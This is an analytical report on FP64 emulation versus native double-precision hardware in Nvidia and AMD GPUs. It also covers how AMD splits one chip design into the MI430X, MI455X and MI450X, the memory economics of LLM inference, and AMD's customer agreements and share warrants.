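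Adding pieces solves this, but Schwarz and colleagues at Nvidia calculate that covering FP64's full range would take about 2,100 bits per number. Their software instead inspects the exponents before each multiplication and works out how many bits the data need. If emulation would be too slow, or the data contain special values such as infinity, the software can use the native FP64 circuits. The checks add less than 10% to the running time.

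This safeguard makes emulation much more practical, since scientists don't have to analyse every matrix themselves. But it means even Nvidia's approach needs some native FP64 to fall back on.

### Nvidia's reliance on emulation

Nvidia has stopped increasing native FP64 throughput from one generation to the next. Hopper reached about 67 TFLOPS on its matrix circuits. For its successor, the B200, The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* lists 40 TFLOPS in both vector and matrix arithmetic. The B300 has only about 1.3 TFLOPS, and Rubin has 33.

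Nvidia also advertises about 200 TFLOPS of emulated FP64 matrix multiplication for Rubin. That is 4.4 times what Blackwell's hardware can do, according to Gülen (2026), who summarises a report in The Register. AMD's claim that the MI430X is 8.7 times as fast as Rubin compares only the native vector rates. In matrix multiplication, the MI430X's 288 TFLOPS would be 1.4 times Rubin's emulated rate.

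Emulation already speeds up some scientific programs. NVIDIA tested it in Quantum Espresso, which calculates the properties of materials from the behaviour of their electrons and relies heavily on matrix multiplication. On an RTX PRO 6000 card, the whole program ran 1.5 times as fast with automatic precision. When the testers reduced the precision to 39 bits, it ran nearly three times as fast and its results agreed to 12 significant digits.

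In BerkeleyGW, another materials program, the automatic setting used more than 55 bits. Fixing the precision at 55 bits was faster, and the errors stayed well within the accepted tolerance. Both programs therefore had more precision than they needed, and native FP64 hardware can't trade the excess for speed.

The speedup from emulation depends partly on how weak the native FP64 hardware is. Schwarz and colleagues report that emulated matrix multiplication was up to 13.2 times as fast as native on the RTX PRO 6000, but only 2.3 times as fast on the GB200, which has far more native FP64.

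Researchers at supercomputing centres in Texas and Pittsburgh have also had some success with emulation. In *A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a tool that intercepts the matrix multiplications in LSMS, a program for calculating electronic structure, and emulates them on the GPU, so they didn't have to change the program's code. They found that accuracy depended on the physical problem as well as on the number of bits, and recommend making the precision adjustable.

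Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* describes a project to find out when Nvidia's emulation is safe and when it has "hidden" drawbacks. One aim is to measure how the range of values in a matrix affects speed, since a wide range means the software has to use more pieces.

### What AMD's researchers found

AMD published its most detailed evidence in November 2026, in a paper whose six authors all work for the company. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) examines which programs could use emulation at all, then tests emulated matrix multiplication on three GPUs.

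#### Which programs could use it

The researchers ran 47 configurations of 11 applications and benchmarks on AMD's MI350X and MI355X. The programs cover subjects such as heat conduction, fluid dynamics, neutron transport and molecular dynamics. For each of 131 kernels (the parts of a program that run on the GPU), they measured speed and the number of FP64 operations per byte moved to or from memory.

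They then compared each kernel with the GPU's "roofline", the highest speed the chip's arithmetic and memory allow. Memory limits kernels that do few operations per byte, and arithmetic limits those that do many. The two limits meet at the "ridge point", the chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth.

Memory limited most of the workloads. Only one of the eleven programs did mostly FP64 matrix multiplication, so the Ozaki scheme could help the other ten only a little. The researchers conclude that emulation suits less than 10% of the "HPC ecosystem".

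One program in eleven is 9%, but the sample is too small and selective to support such a precise figure, and the study doesn't weight the programs by computing time. Several are simplified stand-ins for real applications, and BabelStream only measures memory speed. The one program suited to emulation is presumably Linpack, which is also a benchmark. The sample leaves out electronic-structure programs such as Quantum Espresso, BerkeleyGW and LSMS, where emulation has worked best. At a centre where many people study materials, the share of work suited to emulation could easily be well above 10%.

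But the more general finding is convincing, because codes for fluids, heat and particle transport are common at supercomputing centres and don't consist mainly of large matrix multiplications.

#### Speed and memory

The second part of the study used GEMMul8, an implementation of Ozaki II from the Japanese research institute RIKEN. The table gives some of the measured speeds in TFLOPS. Emulation used 16 divisors with 8-bit integers on the MI355X and B200, and 12 divisors with FP8 on the GB300.

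| Matrix width | MI355X native | MI355X emulated | B200 native | B200 emulated | GB300 native | GB300 emulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 38 | 7 | 27 | 8 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| 4,096 | 66 | 66 | 35 | 74 | 1.1 | 31 |
| 32,768 | 66 | 134 | 36 | 127 | 1.1 | 74 |

Emulation is slow on small matrices because preparing the data and assembling the result take most of the time. Preparation time grows with the square of the matrix width and multiplication time with its cube, so emulation becomes more worthwhile as matrices get larger. On large matrices, it was twice as fast as native FP64, even on AMD's own GPU.

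Emulation also handles awkward matrix sizes poorly. GPUs multiply matrices in blocks of a fixed size, and a width of 4,097 leaves most of the last block empty. Native multiplication lost less than 5% of its speed at such sizes, while emulation could lose more than 25% because it repeats the waste in every short multiplication.

The GB300 results also show how much emulation depends on decisions chip designers make for AI. Nvidia cut the chip's 8-bit integer rate along with its FP64 rate, and the integer version of the scheme never exceeded 12 TFLOPS. The FP8 version was several times as fast but needed almost twice as much additional memory. If AI developers stop using a format, scientists who rely on it for emulation may have to rewrite their software for the next chip.

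Memory use is a serious drawback of the method as tested. Two matrices with a width of 40,960 and their product take about 37.5 GB. Emulation with 16 divisors added 83 GB of temporary data, roughly tripling the total. At that ratio, Rubin's 288 GB could hold about 93 GB of matrices, while the MI430X could use almost all of its 432 GB for matrices. Software can reduce the overhead by processing large matrices in sections, and NVIDIA lists lower memory use among its planned improvements.

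#### Accuracy

In January 2026, AMD's Nicholas Malaya, who also co-wrote the study, had argued that emulation breaks down in "less well conditioned systems", such as those in materials science and combustion (quoted in TechBriefly, 2026). Nvidia's Dan Ernst maintained that emulation was at least as accurate as the company's matrix hardware.

AMD's own tests partly support Ernst. The researchers multiplied matrices with condition numbers from 1 to 10^17, and the error of the emulated result didn't grow as the condition number rose. Malaya may have meant that problems appear when a program solves a system of equations, which takes many steps, but the study tested only single multiplications.

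They did make emulation fail by multiplying the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and dividing the matching rows of the other by the same powers. This leaves the product mathematically unchanged, and native FP64 gave the same result as before. The emulated result became less accurate as the range of the powers increased, and was clearly wrong once the powers reached about 2^34, or 17 billion, in either direction.

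Real programs can have a similar problem if one matrix contains, for example, pressures of 100,000 pascals and chemical concentrations of a trillionth. But GEMMul8 used a fixed number of divisors in this test, and AMD didn't test Nvidia's software, which adjusts the precision to avoid this failure. The experiment is good evidence against emulation without safeguards, but it provides little evidence about the accuracy of Nvidia's product. With safeguards, a wide range of values should mostly slow the calculation down.

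One result favours emulation, which produced exactly the same bits on all three GPUs, while native FP64 results differed slightly between GPUs and differed more at high condition numbers. Emulated results still don't match native ones bit for bit, as *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes, so a laboratory that switches methods has to check its programs again.

### Emulation beyond matrix multiplication

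Programmers can also emulate FP64 in code that doesn't multiply matrices. *Concurrent Use of FP32 and FP64 Computing Units on GPUs* (2026) describes a method for fluid simulations that stores each value as the sum of two FP32 numbers. The pair has about 48 significant bits, or 14 decimal digits, but it can't represent numbers as large or as small as FP64 can.

With this method, an addition takes 11 FP32 instructions and a multiplication takes 7. A GPU can normally do both together in one instruction, so the method needs 18 instead of one. It is faster than native FP64 only if the chip is more than 18 times as fast in FP32 as in FP64. The method may help on a chip like the B300, which has 1.3 TFLOPS of native FP64. Rubin would need nearly 600 TFLOPS in FP32 to match its native FP64 circuits, far more than its vector hardware can do.

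Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's supercomputing centre in Kobe, makes a more ambitious proposal in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026). He argues that software can rewrite many other scientific calculations as matrix operations and emulate them in FP8. To avoid the extra memory traffic that AMD criticises, the software would create the short pieces inside the chip and never store them in main memory.

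Matsuoka and AMD agree that a shortage of native FP64 circuits can slow simulations. His example is a stencil, a calculation that updates each cell of a grid from its neighbours and does about half an operation per byte. The B300's memory is fast enough to support 4 TFLOPS on a stencil, but its native FP64 circuits can only reach 1.3. AMD would add more FP64 circuits, while Matsuoka would use the FP8 circuits that would otherwise be idle.

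He allows for important exceptions. Multiplying a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a vector involves so little arithmetic that splitting up the inputs takes longer than the calculation itself, so with current software he would leave it to the native circuits. Three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which are common in turbulence simulations, would take five to seven times as long on the B300 as they would if memory were the only limit, and would need hardware changes to run at full speed.

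His conclusions come mostly from a mathematical model, and he plans to publish measurements in a later part. The model has already needed large corrections. Nvidia engineers pointed out that it omitted the work of splitting the inputs, and early versions used an FP8 rate for Rubin that was less than a quarter of the official one.

For large square matrices, the corrected model predicts about 235 TFLOPS on Rubin, half the theoretical ceiling of 473. The same formula gives a ceiling of about 540 TFLOPS for AMD's MI455X, because it has slightly more FP8 throughput than Rubin. If software could reach half of that, the MI455X would come close to the MI430X's native peak in this one kind of calculation.

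### Who benefits from 288 TFLOPS

The MI430X's ridge point is its FP64 throughput (288 TFLOPS) divided by its memory bandwidth (23.3 TB/s), or about 12 operations per byte. Programs that do fewer operations per byte cannot use all of its FP64 throughput. Świrydowicz and colleagues calculate ridge points of 1.5 for Rubin and 0.21 for the MI455X.

The table applies the roofline method to native FP64 on the three chips, with the highest possible speeds in TFLOPS.

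| Operations per byte | MI455X | Rubin | MI430X | MI430X compared with Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 1.06 times |
| 0.5 | 5 | 11 | 12 | 1.06 times |
| 3 | 5 | 33 | 70 | 2.1 times |
| 6 | 5 | 33 | 140 | 4.2 times |
| 12.4 or more | 5 | 33 | 288 | 8.7 times |

The first row is for multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector. Each stored number takes 8 bytes, plus 4 bytes for its position, and the chip does two operations with it. The MI430X would reach only 1.3% of its peak, and AMD's AI chip would be just as fast. The second row is for Matsuoka's stencil, on which the MI430X is more than twice as fast as the MI455X but barely faster than Rubin.

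Large matrix multiplications belong in the bottom row. If the chip reads each matrix only once, the number of operations per byte is the matrix width divided by 12, so a width of about 150 is enough to reach the ridge point. But Rubin can emulate these multiplications at around 200 TFLOPS, at least when the matrices are large, so the MI430X's advantage is greatest for programs that do several operations per byte without relying on large matrix multiplications.

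AMD's study estimates that Rubin's native FP64 would limit about 50 of the 131 kernels, and that the MI455X's would limit about 100. This is strong evidence that the MI455X is a poor general-purpose chip for science. The evidence against Rubin is weaker, because the other 80 or so kernels would gain at most 6% from switching to the MI430X, and the 50 include any matrix multiplications that Rubin could emulate.

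Programs usually mix different kinds of kernels. If a program spends half its time on Rubin in kernels like the stencil and half in kernels that do six operations per byte, the MI430X would run the second half 4.2 times as fast and the first only slightly faster. The whole program would run about 1.7 times as fast. Whether that justifies the purchase depends on the price, and on how much a centre values the extra memory and being able to keep old code unchanged.

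### Projected gains and the size of an exaFLOPS machine

AMD compares the MI430X with its MI300A, an earlier chip that combines CPU and GPU cores. Peddie reports that AMD projects gains of 3.96 to 5.57 times on four benchmarks covering dense arithmetic, mixed precision, memory bandwidth and communication. AMD measured the MI300A but only modelled the MI430X, so the projections could change once AMD can test finished chips.

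Some of these gains come from higher memory bandwidth rather than the additional FP64. The MI300A's peak memory bandwidth is 5.3 TB/s, and the MI430X has 4.4 times as much. A program limited by memory bandwidth could therefore run about four times as fast on the new chip even if AMD hadn't added any FP64 circuits. Most owners of older systems can expect a large improvement, but other accelerators with HBM4 would also provide much of it.

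On the BabelStream memory benchmark, AMD projects about 86% of peak bandwidth, or 20 TB/s. On Linpack (HPL), which solves a huge system of equations and is used to rank the world's fastest supercomputers, AMD projects about 66% of the FP64 peak, or 190 TFLOPS per GPU.

An exaFLOPS is a million TFLOPS. If each MI430X delivered 190 TFLOPS, a supercomputer would need about 5,300 of them to reach an exaFLOPS, in roughly 1,300 four-GPU nodes. At their theoretical peak, about 3,500 GPUs would be enough. The real number would probably be higher than 5,300, because communication between thousands of GPUs takes time and some fail during long runs.

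If Rubin also reached 66% of its peak, it would take about 46,000 GPUs with native FP64, or about 7,600 with emulation at 200 TFLOPS. Linpack consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, so it suits emulation unusually well. A contributor to the developer-forum discussion *Nvidia and fp64?* notes that Nvidia already offers a version of the benchmark that uses emulation. A centre that chose between the two chips by their Linpack scores could badly underestimate the difference for programs that emulation doesn't help, and overestimate it for programs limited mainly by memory speed.

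## How one chip design becomes several products

The MI430X has 58 times the peak double-precision throughput of the MI455X, yet the two accelerators probably have most of their parts in common. A chip company can get several products out of one design in three ways:

- It can design different silicon for part of the chip, such as compute circuits for another number format.
- It can keep the same silicon and leave out or switch off some of it.
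- It can put the same chip in a different system, with other links, cooling or power limits.

AMD told investors that the MI430X uses a different compute chiplet from the MI455X. AMD lists up to 256 processing units for both chips, so they differ in what each unit contains. The MI450X, which AMD added on 12 November 2026, is an MI455X with less memory.

The MI350X and MI355X, from AMD's previous generation, have the same chiplets but are made for different systems. The liquid-cooled MI355X can draw 400 watts more, and its peak performance is about 10% higher.

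AMD has not disclosed enough about the MI440X to show which of these methods it used.

The table lists peak figures for the family, and those for the MI430X are projections. According to ServerNews, the MI450X has the same compute as the MI455X, so the table repeats AMD's published MI455X figures for the MI450X.

| Product | Compute | FP4 | FP64 | HBM4 memory | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI455X | 256 units designed for AI | 40.3 PFLOPS | 5 TFLOPS | 432 GB | 72-GPU Helios rack |
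| MI450X | Same as MI455X | 40.3 PFLOPS | 5 TFLOPS | 288 GB | Helios rack |
| MI430X | Up to 256 units designed for double precision | 9.2 PFLOPS | 288 TFLOPS | 432 GB | Four-GPU node |
| MI440X | | | | | Eight-GPU server |

### Which parts can stay the same

The MI455X consists of two similar halves. xpu.pub's *Ain't Too Proud* (2026) describes each half as a base die (a die is a single piece of silicon) with four compute dies on top and six memory stacks beside it. An I/O die next to each base die handles external connections.

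Only the compute dies use TSMC's 2-nanometre process. The base and I/O dies use a cheaper 3-nanometre process because they gain less from the newest transistors. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026) explains that this split lets AMD balance performance against cost and wafer supply.

AMD loses less silicon to defects this way but takes on more risk when it joins the parts. If attaching each of the 24 chiplets and memory stacks failed 1% of the time, 21% of the finished packages would be faulty. If it failed 0.1% of the time, 2.4% would be. ServeTheHome describes this as a bet that bad joins will cost less than bad dies.

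ServeTheHome expects AMD to build the MI430X by putting new compute dies on the MI455X's existing base dies. AMD has confirmed only the new compute chiplet, but the specifications are consistent with reused base dies. The memory controllers are on the base dies, and both products have the same memory capacity and bandwidth.

AMD could reuse the I/O dies too. Shan and colleagues report that the two in the MI455X are identical, each with 72 lanes that can run several protocols at different speeds. One connects to the rack's switches, and the other to the CPU and network cards. Each link between two MI430Xs carries 128 GB/s in each direction, which is what 16 of these lanes provide at 64 Gbit/s each. Three such links and one to a CPU would need 64 lanes, so one I/O die could supply them and leave the other for network cards.

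A new compute die has to fit the space and connection points on the base die. To add double-precision circuits, AMD therefore has to remove something else from the compute die rather than enlarge it.

### Do narrower chips save area and power?

AMD's earlier accelerators served both AI and scientific computing. A 2025 article, quoted in the forum thread *AMD to split flagship AI GPUs into specialized lineups*, argued that this lowered the maximum performance for both. Tom's Hardware similarly argued at CES that AMD can reduce power use and cost by tailoring each chip to one range of precision and removing redundant circuits.

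The MI455X has 4.4 times the MI430X's FP4 throughput and one fifty-eighth of its FP64 throughput. In each clock cycle, one MI455X processing unit does 65,536 operations in FP4 but only 8 in FP64. The MI430X's peak figures imply 16,384 and 512 per unit if it runs at 2.2 GHz. By this rough estimate, AMD gave up 504 FP64 operations per unit per cycle by choosing the AI design and gained 49,152 in FP4, or about 98 for each one lost.

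This exchange is plausible within the same area. The size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits. FP64 has 53 and FP4 has two, so one FP64 multiplier takes about as much space as 700 FP4 multipliers. But the wires and registers that deliver the numbers grow only in proportion to the total number of bits, which gives a ratio of 16. The actual ratio of 98 lies between the two. AMD has not published the area of either compute die, so it is not known whether they are the same size.

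The MI455X has four times the FP4 throughput of the previous generation's MI355X. The MI430X has about 3.5 times the FP64 throughput of the MI300X, AMD's previous flagship for scientific computing, according to ServeTheHome. But the MI430X's peak FP4 throughput only matches the 9.2 PFLOPS that AMD lists for the MI350X from 2025, despite a newer manufacturing process. AMD seems to have used the gains from that process for FP4 in the MI455X and for FP64 in the MI430X.

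The evidence for lower power consumption is weaker. A chip can cut most of the power to circuits it isn't using, so the main drawback of unused FP64 circuits is the area they take up.

AMD could also have combined the two kinds of compute die in one package, as a reader suggested in the same forum thread. With four of each, the package would peak at about 25 PFLOPS in FP4 and 147 TFLOPS in FP64. A centre that bought equal numbers of MI455Xs and MI430Xs would get the same average peak performance per GPU, and it could choose a different ratio to suit its work. The mixed package would be better only for programs that constantly switch between simulation and AI, because their data could stay in one place.

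### What separate chips cost

A second compute die needs its own design, testing and set of manufacturing masks, all for a 2-nanometre process. AMD has not said what this costs. At AMD's projected Linpack speed, a supercomputer needs about 5,300 MI430Xs to reach an exaFLOPS. If the second die cost $300 million to develop and AMD sold enough GPUs for three such machines, that would come to nearly $19,000 per GPU.

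The same $300 million would add only about $1,000 to the cost of each MI455X if it were spread over one gigawatt of Helios racks, which hold roughly 290,000 GPUs at 246 kW per rack. Specialisation therefore costs more per GPU in a smaller market. Chiplets help because AMD doesn't have to redesign the rest of the package, but either scientific buyers must still pay a high price for their own compute die or AMD must accept a lower profit.

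Software adds to the cost. Shan and colleagues point out that the MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD has to write and test separate code for each. Nvidia's Rubin, by contrast, uses instructions very similar to its predecessor's. AMD had planned to run nightly automated tests of two widely used inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, on the MI455X by July 2026. It missed that target, and Shan and colleagues heard that the new date was October.

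They blame a shortage of GPUs available to AMD's own developers. AMD was about to add 2,000 MI355Xs for internal use and planned to add another 6,000 GPUs later in 2026, but they estimate that Nvidia's developers would still have more than ten times as many. Each additional product also needs a share of this testing capacity.

How much new software each variant needs depends on what AMD changes. The MI450X should need little new code because its compute dies are the same. The MI430X runs the same ROCm software, and Peddie writes that developers can move models between the three products without rewriting them. But those models may still run slowly. The fastest code for a matrix multiplication depends on how quickly the chip does arithmetic relative to how quickly it fetches data, and that balance is very different on the MI430X.

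AMD also has to predict how many of each product it will sell, because chips take months to make and it can't turn a wafer of AI compute dies into MI430Xs if scientific orders exceed its forecast. If the AI products and the MI430X use the same base dies, AMD can postpone part of the decision until it bonds the compute dies onto them. It can choose between the MI455X and the MI450X even later, when it adds the memory.

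### Versioning

Economists call it "versioning" when a company sells several versions of a product at different prices and lets buyers choose. This helps a company that doesn't know how much each buyer would pay.

Suppose half of AMD's customers handle long documents and would pay $50,000 for a GPU with 432 GB of memory or $38,000 for one with 288 GB. The other half run smaller models and would pay $36,000 for the larger version or $35,000 for the smaller one. If AMD sold only the larger version, it would earn the most by charging $36,000, which brings in $72,000 from one customer of each type.

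If AMD sold both versions, it could charge $35,000 for the smaller one and just under $47,000 for the larger one, a total of almost $82,000. It couldn't charge the full $50,000 for the larger one because the first group would then buy the smaller one, which is worth $3,000 more to them than its price.

In the purest form of versioning, the cheaper version costs just as much to make. Intel did this in 1991 with early 486SX processors, which were ordinary 486 chips with the floating-point circuits disabled.

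AMD also disables two of the 34 processing units on every MI455X compute die so that it can use dies with defects. If each unit had a 1% chance of being faulty, a die with exactly 32 units would have no faulty units only 72% of the time. A die with 34 would have at least 32 working units 99.5% of the time, provided that either spare could replace any faulty unit. AMD's previous generation had four spare units per compute die, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs*.

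Neither the MI430X nor the MI455X is a reduced form of the other, so they are not versions in the economists' narrow sense. Even at the same price, some buyers would choose one and some the other. The MI450X is a much clearer case of a version, because there would be almost no reason to buy it if it cost as much as the MI455X.

### The MI450X: the same chip with less memory

The MI450X has 288 GB of HBM4, a third less than the MI455X, but the same 23.3 TB/s of bandwidth and the same network links. Peddie reports that the MI450X has eight memory stacks instead of twelve. If so, each data pin would have to run at 11.4 Gbit/s, which is 50% faster than on the MI455X and also faster than the memory in Nvidia's Rubin, which suppliers had trouble making.

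It seems more likely that AMD kept all twelve stacks and used smaller ones. Twelve stacks of 24 GB also make 288 GB, and they could run at the MI455X's speed. A 24 GB stack needs eight layers of memory chips, while a 36 GB stack, the size ServeTheHome gives for the MI455X, needs twelve. AMD could then build three MI450Xs with the memory chips needed for two MI455Xs, which would help when memory is scarce.

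#### Which models fit

GamesBeat's *AMD unveils Instinct MI430X GPU for AI supercomputing* reports that, according to AMD, the MI350P can hold up to 260 billion FP4 parameters in its 144 GB of memory. Scaled by memory, the MI450X could hold about 520 billion and the MI455X about 780 billion. Models of these sizes would leave only about a tenth of the memory for everything else, including users' conversations.

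For each token of a conversation, a typical model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in every layer. A model with 120 layers that stores 1,024 keys and 1,024 values per layer, at one byte each, needs about 250 kilobytes per token. The table shows how many tokens fit on one GPU, across all its users' conversations, if the weights take half a byte per parameter. The figures don't account for working space and are based on 250 kilobytes per token for every model size.

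| Model size | Weights | Tokens on the MI450X | Tokens on the MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters | 50 GB | 950,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 400 billion | 200 GB | 350,000 | 930,000 |
| 500 billion | 250 GB | 150,000 | 730,000 |
| 700 billion | 350 GB | Does not fit | 330,000 |

Whatever the model's size, the MI455X has room for about 576,000 more tokens of context than the MI450X. That is 60% more for a small model, but almost five times as much for a model with 500 billion parameters. A model that only just fits on the MI450X could run on it, but with few users or short conversations.

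Software can divide a model among the 72 GPUs in a rack, so Peddie's claim that workloads above 288 GB need the MI455X is true only of a single GPU. With MI450Xs, a Helios rack would have 20.7 TB of memory, the same as Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. A model with a trillion FP4 parameters takes up 0.5 TB of that. The rest could hold about 800 conversations of 100,000 tokens each, compared with 1,200 in a rack of MI455Xs.

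Training a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 TB of memory, which would leave less than 5 TB for intermediate results in a rack of MI450Xs and about 15 TB in a rack of MI455Xs.

#### When the extra memory is useful

Bandwidth limits how much of the larger memory an operator can use at once. Reading all 288 GB on the MI450X takes at least 12.4 milliseconds, so a GPU that reads its whole memory for each new token can generate at most 81 tokens per second for each user. The MI455X's larger memory lowers that maximum to 54.

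If an operator promises every user 80 tokens per second, either GPU can read only about 290 GB in the time available for each token. At that speed, the MI455X's additional memory can't hold more active conversations, but it can store paused ones so that the model doesn't have to reprocess them when the user returns. The MI450X could therefore be almost as good for an operator that sells fast responses. An operator that processes documents overnight can accept lower speeds and fill the larger memory.

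According to ServerNews, AMD broadly recommends the MI450X for work that fits in its memory, and the MI455X for larger models, longer contexts or more simultaneous requests. Peddie expects the MI450X to reduce buyers' capital costs, but AMD has published no price, so buyers can't tell whether the saving makes up for the lost capacity.

### A half-size chip for Meta

Shan and colleagues report that most of Meta's MI455 orders are for a custom version that AMD has not announced. It has four compute dies instead of eight, and six memory stacks instead of twelve. The stacks are also shorter, with eight layers of memory chips. Each would hold 24 GB, for a total of 144 GB, a third of the MI455X's capacity.

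The compute and memory counts match those of half an MI455X, so AMD may not need new compute or base dies. It similarly built the MI350P card from half of an MI350X.

Meta's infrastructure teams chose the smaller chip for recommendation systems, which select the posts and advertisements each user sees. These systems often need more CPU work for each GPU than language models do. A CPU that serves four half-size GPUs instead of four full-size ones has half as much GPU hardware to supply with data. Nvidia made a variant of its GB200 rack for Meta, called Ariel, that also provides more CPU capacity relative to GPU capacity.

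Shan and colleagues call the half-size chip "terrible" for training and running language models. They say Meta made the decision before it formed TBD Lab, its group for advanced language models, and that the lab has no interest in the system. Although they believe the full MI455X would be competitive, they expect the lab to prefer Nvidia's Rubin, which would reduce AMD's sales to Meta.

The numbers support much of this criticism. A rack of 72 half-size GPUs would have 10.4 TB of memory, half as much as Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack and less than the 16 TB needed to train a trillion-parameter model. At the MI455X's memory speed, its total bandwidth would be about 840 TB/s, compared with 1,584 TB/s for Nvidia's rack. Shan and colleagues also report that Meta's rack has six slower switches with a quarter of Helios's total switching capacity.

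But the chip would still suit some kinds of inference. It would have the same ratio of bandwidth to capacity as the MI450X, so it could read its whole memory just as quickly. A model with 100 billion parameters would leave 94 GB free on each GPU, enough for about 375,000 tokens in the earlier example. AMD (2026) argues that AI agents, which call tools and search databases between steps, need more CPU capacity than chatbots do. But an operator could get that capacity from separate CPU servers and keep the full-size GPUs.

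A half-size package might have suited another market better. ServeTheHome estimates that an MI455X uses more than 2 kW, so half of one might use a little over 1 kW, close to the air-cooled MI350X. Eight half-size packages would reach about 160 PFLOPS in FP4, more than twice as much as eight MI350Xs, but with only half their memory. There is no evidence that AMD planned the MI440X this way, but the Meta chip suggests that AMD had suitable parts for a smaller server product.

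### Market, memory or customer?

AMD first divided the products by market, but the boundaries have changed several times. At the July 2026 launch, AMD (2026) distinguished two products partly by the systems they go into, with the MI455X in Helios and the MI430X in traditional scientific installations that connect GPUs directly. In August it instead described three "buying scenarios" and gave the enterprise role to the MI350P, which it counted as part of the MI400 series although the card uses the previous generation's architecture.

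Networking had influenced the division from early on. In 2025 TechPowerUp linked AMD's plans to delays in UALink switches, which left small groups of directly connected GPUs for scientific computing and Ethernet for large AI systems. (It used the name "MI450X" for the large AI chip, not for the reduced-memory product of November 2026.)

AMD now divides the family by all three criteria, each of which determines a different part of the product. It chooses the compute die to suit the kind of arithmetic a market needs, as the MI430X shows. It offers two memory sizes within the market for Helios racks. If Shan and colleagues are right, a customer as large as Meta can also order its own combination of existing parts.

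These choices depend on how much each change costs. A different compute die requires a new 2-nanometre design, so AMD needs a whole market to justify it. Smaller memory stacks require much less engineering, so a narrower group of buyers can justify them. A half-size package falls between the two in cost, because AMD has to design and test a new assembly even if it already makes the dies. One customer's order can be large enough to pay for that work.

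## Who buys each product, and when it ships

Customer commitments differ widely across AMD's three markets. By December 2026, three AI companies had signed agreements for up to 14 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs, starting with Helios racks. At least four public supercomputers were due to use the MI430X. No buyer or server maker had publicly committed to the MI440X.

### Gigawatts for the MI455X

The largest AI companies measure their orders by the electricity the equipment will use. At 246 kW per rack, one gigawatt powers about 4,100 Helios racks, which hold about 290,000 MI455Xs.

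| Buyer | Announced | Size | First stage | What AMD offered in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 GW over several generations | 1 GW of the MI450 series from the second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 GW over several generations | 1 GW from the second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | MI455Xs in Helios racks | $5 billion investment in Anthropic |

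The 14 GW total overstates the orders for the MI455X. AMD (2025) assigned the MI450 series only to the first of OpenAI's six gigawatts. AMD plans to release the MI500 series in 2027 and the MI600 series in 2028, so OpenAI and Meta will probably buy mostly newer chips later on.

Meta's binding commitment also covers only the "initial one (1) gigawatt equivalent" of six gigawatts, according to an AMD filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, a corporate-governance data service. AMD told shareholders in March 2026 that the first gigawatt of shipments would use the Helios architecture, although most of Meta's orders are reportedly for a custom half-size chip.

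Under the terms in the same filing, Meta can buy through authorised third parties, provided the GPUs are for Meta's sole benefit. A cloud company's order could therefore be part of Meta's gigawatt, so adding up all the deployments that AMD and its customers announce may count some GPUs twice.

Anthropic's agreement is the smallest of the three but may involve the most MI455Xs. At the July launch, AMD (2026) specified up to 2 GW of that chip in Helios racks but gave no minimum. If OpenAI and Meta each buy only their first gigawatt from this generation, Anthropic's full 2 GW would equal their combined total.

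The Anthropic deal includes a multiyear collaboration in which engineers use Anthropic's model Claude to improve AMD's ROCm software. Lisa Su told investors in November that one Anthropic engineer had used Claude to get the company's newest model running on MI355X racks in a weekend, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's record of the call, *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). If that is typical, the effort of moving software from Nvidia to AMD matters less to leading AI developers than it used to. But Anthropic is an unusual customer, and the MI355X has a different instruction set from the MI455X.

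Microsoft plans to install Helios "at scale" in its Azure cloud to run advanced models, but AMD's second-quarter results did not give a quantity (AMD, 2026). In October 2025, Oracle said it planned to start with 50,000 GPUs, or about 700 racks (0.17 GW), in the third quarter of 2026. AMD also lists as Helios customers three smaller cloud companies (TensorWave, Vultr and Cirrascale) and HUMAIN, an AI company backed by the Saudi state. HUMAIN's choice is another sign that states and state-backed companies don't necessarily buy the chip that AMD markets for sovereign AI.

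### How the share warrants work as a rebate

OpenAI and Meta each hold a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Each company can buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent apiece, or $1.6 million for the full amount. They earn this right in stages, called tranches, as they buy more GPUs. The first tranche depends on the first gigawatt of GPUs. Later tranches also require AMD's share price to reach certain targets, up to $600 for the last, and the customers have to meet technical and commercial conditions.

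The shares reduce the effective price of the GPUs. Suppose a customer pays $20 billion for a gigawatt of GPUs and, for reaching that milestone, receives 25 million shares for $250,000. If the shares trade at $200, they are worth $5 billion, so the customer has in effect paid $15 billion for the GPUs, a discount of 25%. At $400 per share, the discount is 50%. The customer can keep the shares or sell them to help pay for the next gigawatt.

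AMD gives this rebate in shares instead of cash, which reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. AMD had 1,631 million shares outstanding in April 2026, according to its first-quarter report to the US securities regulator (*Form 10-Q*, 2026). If both customers earned and used their full warrants, AMD would issue another 320 million shares, and existing shareholders would own about 84% of the company.

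AMD has reasonable grounds for paying its customers this way. OpenAI and Meta took a risk by choosing AMD's first rack-scale system before it existed, and they get the largest reward only if they buy many GPUs and AMD's share price rises a lot. They also have a reason to help AMD fix its software. Shareholders who give up 16% of the company could still gain a lot if it becomes much more valuable.

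But the warrants make the agreements weaker evidence that the MI455X can compete with Nvidia's Rubin on its merits, because a customer might well choose Helios at half price even if they wouldn't at full price. AMD estimates that Helios produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar, based on projected hourly prices for the GPUs. The footnote to that claim doesn't mention warrants, so AMD's shareholders can't tell from the estimate how much of the customers' advantage they are paying for.

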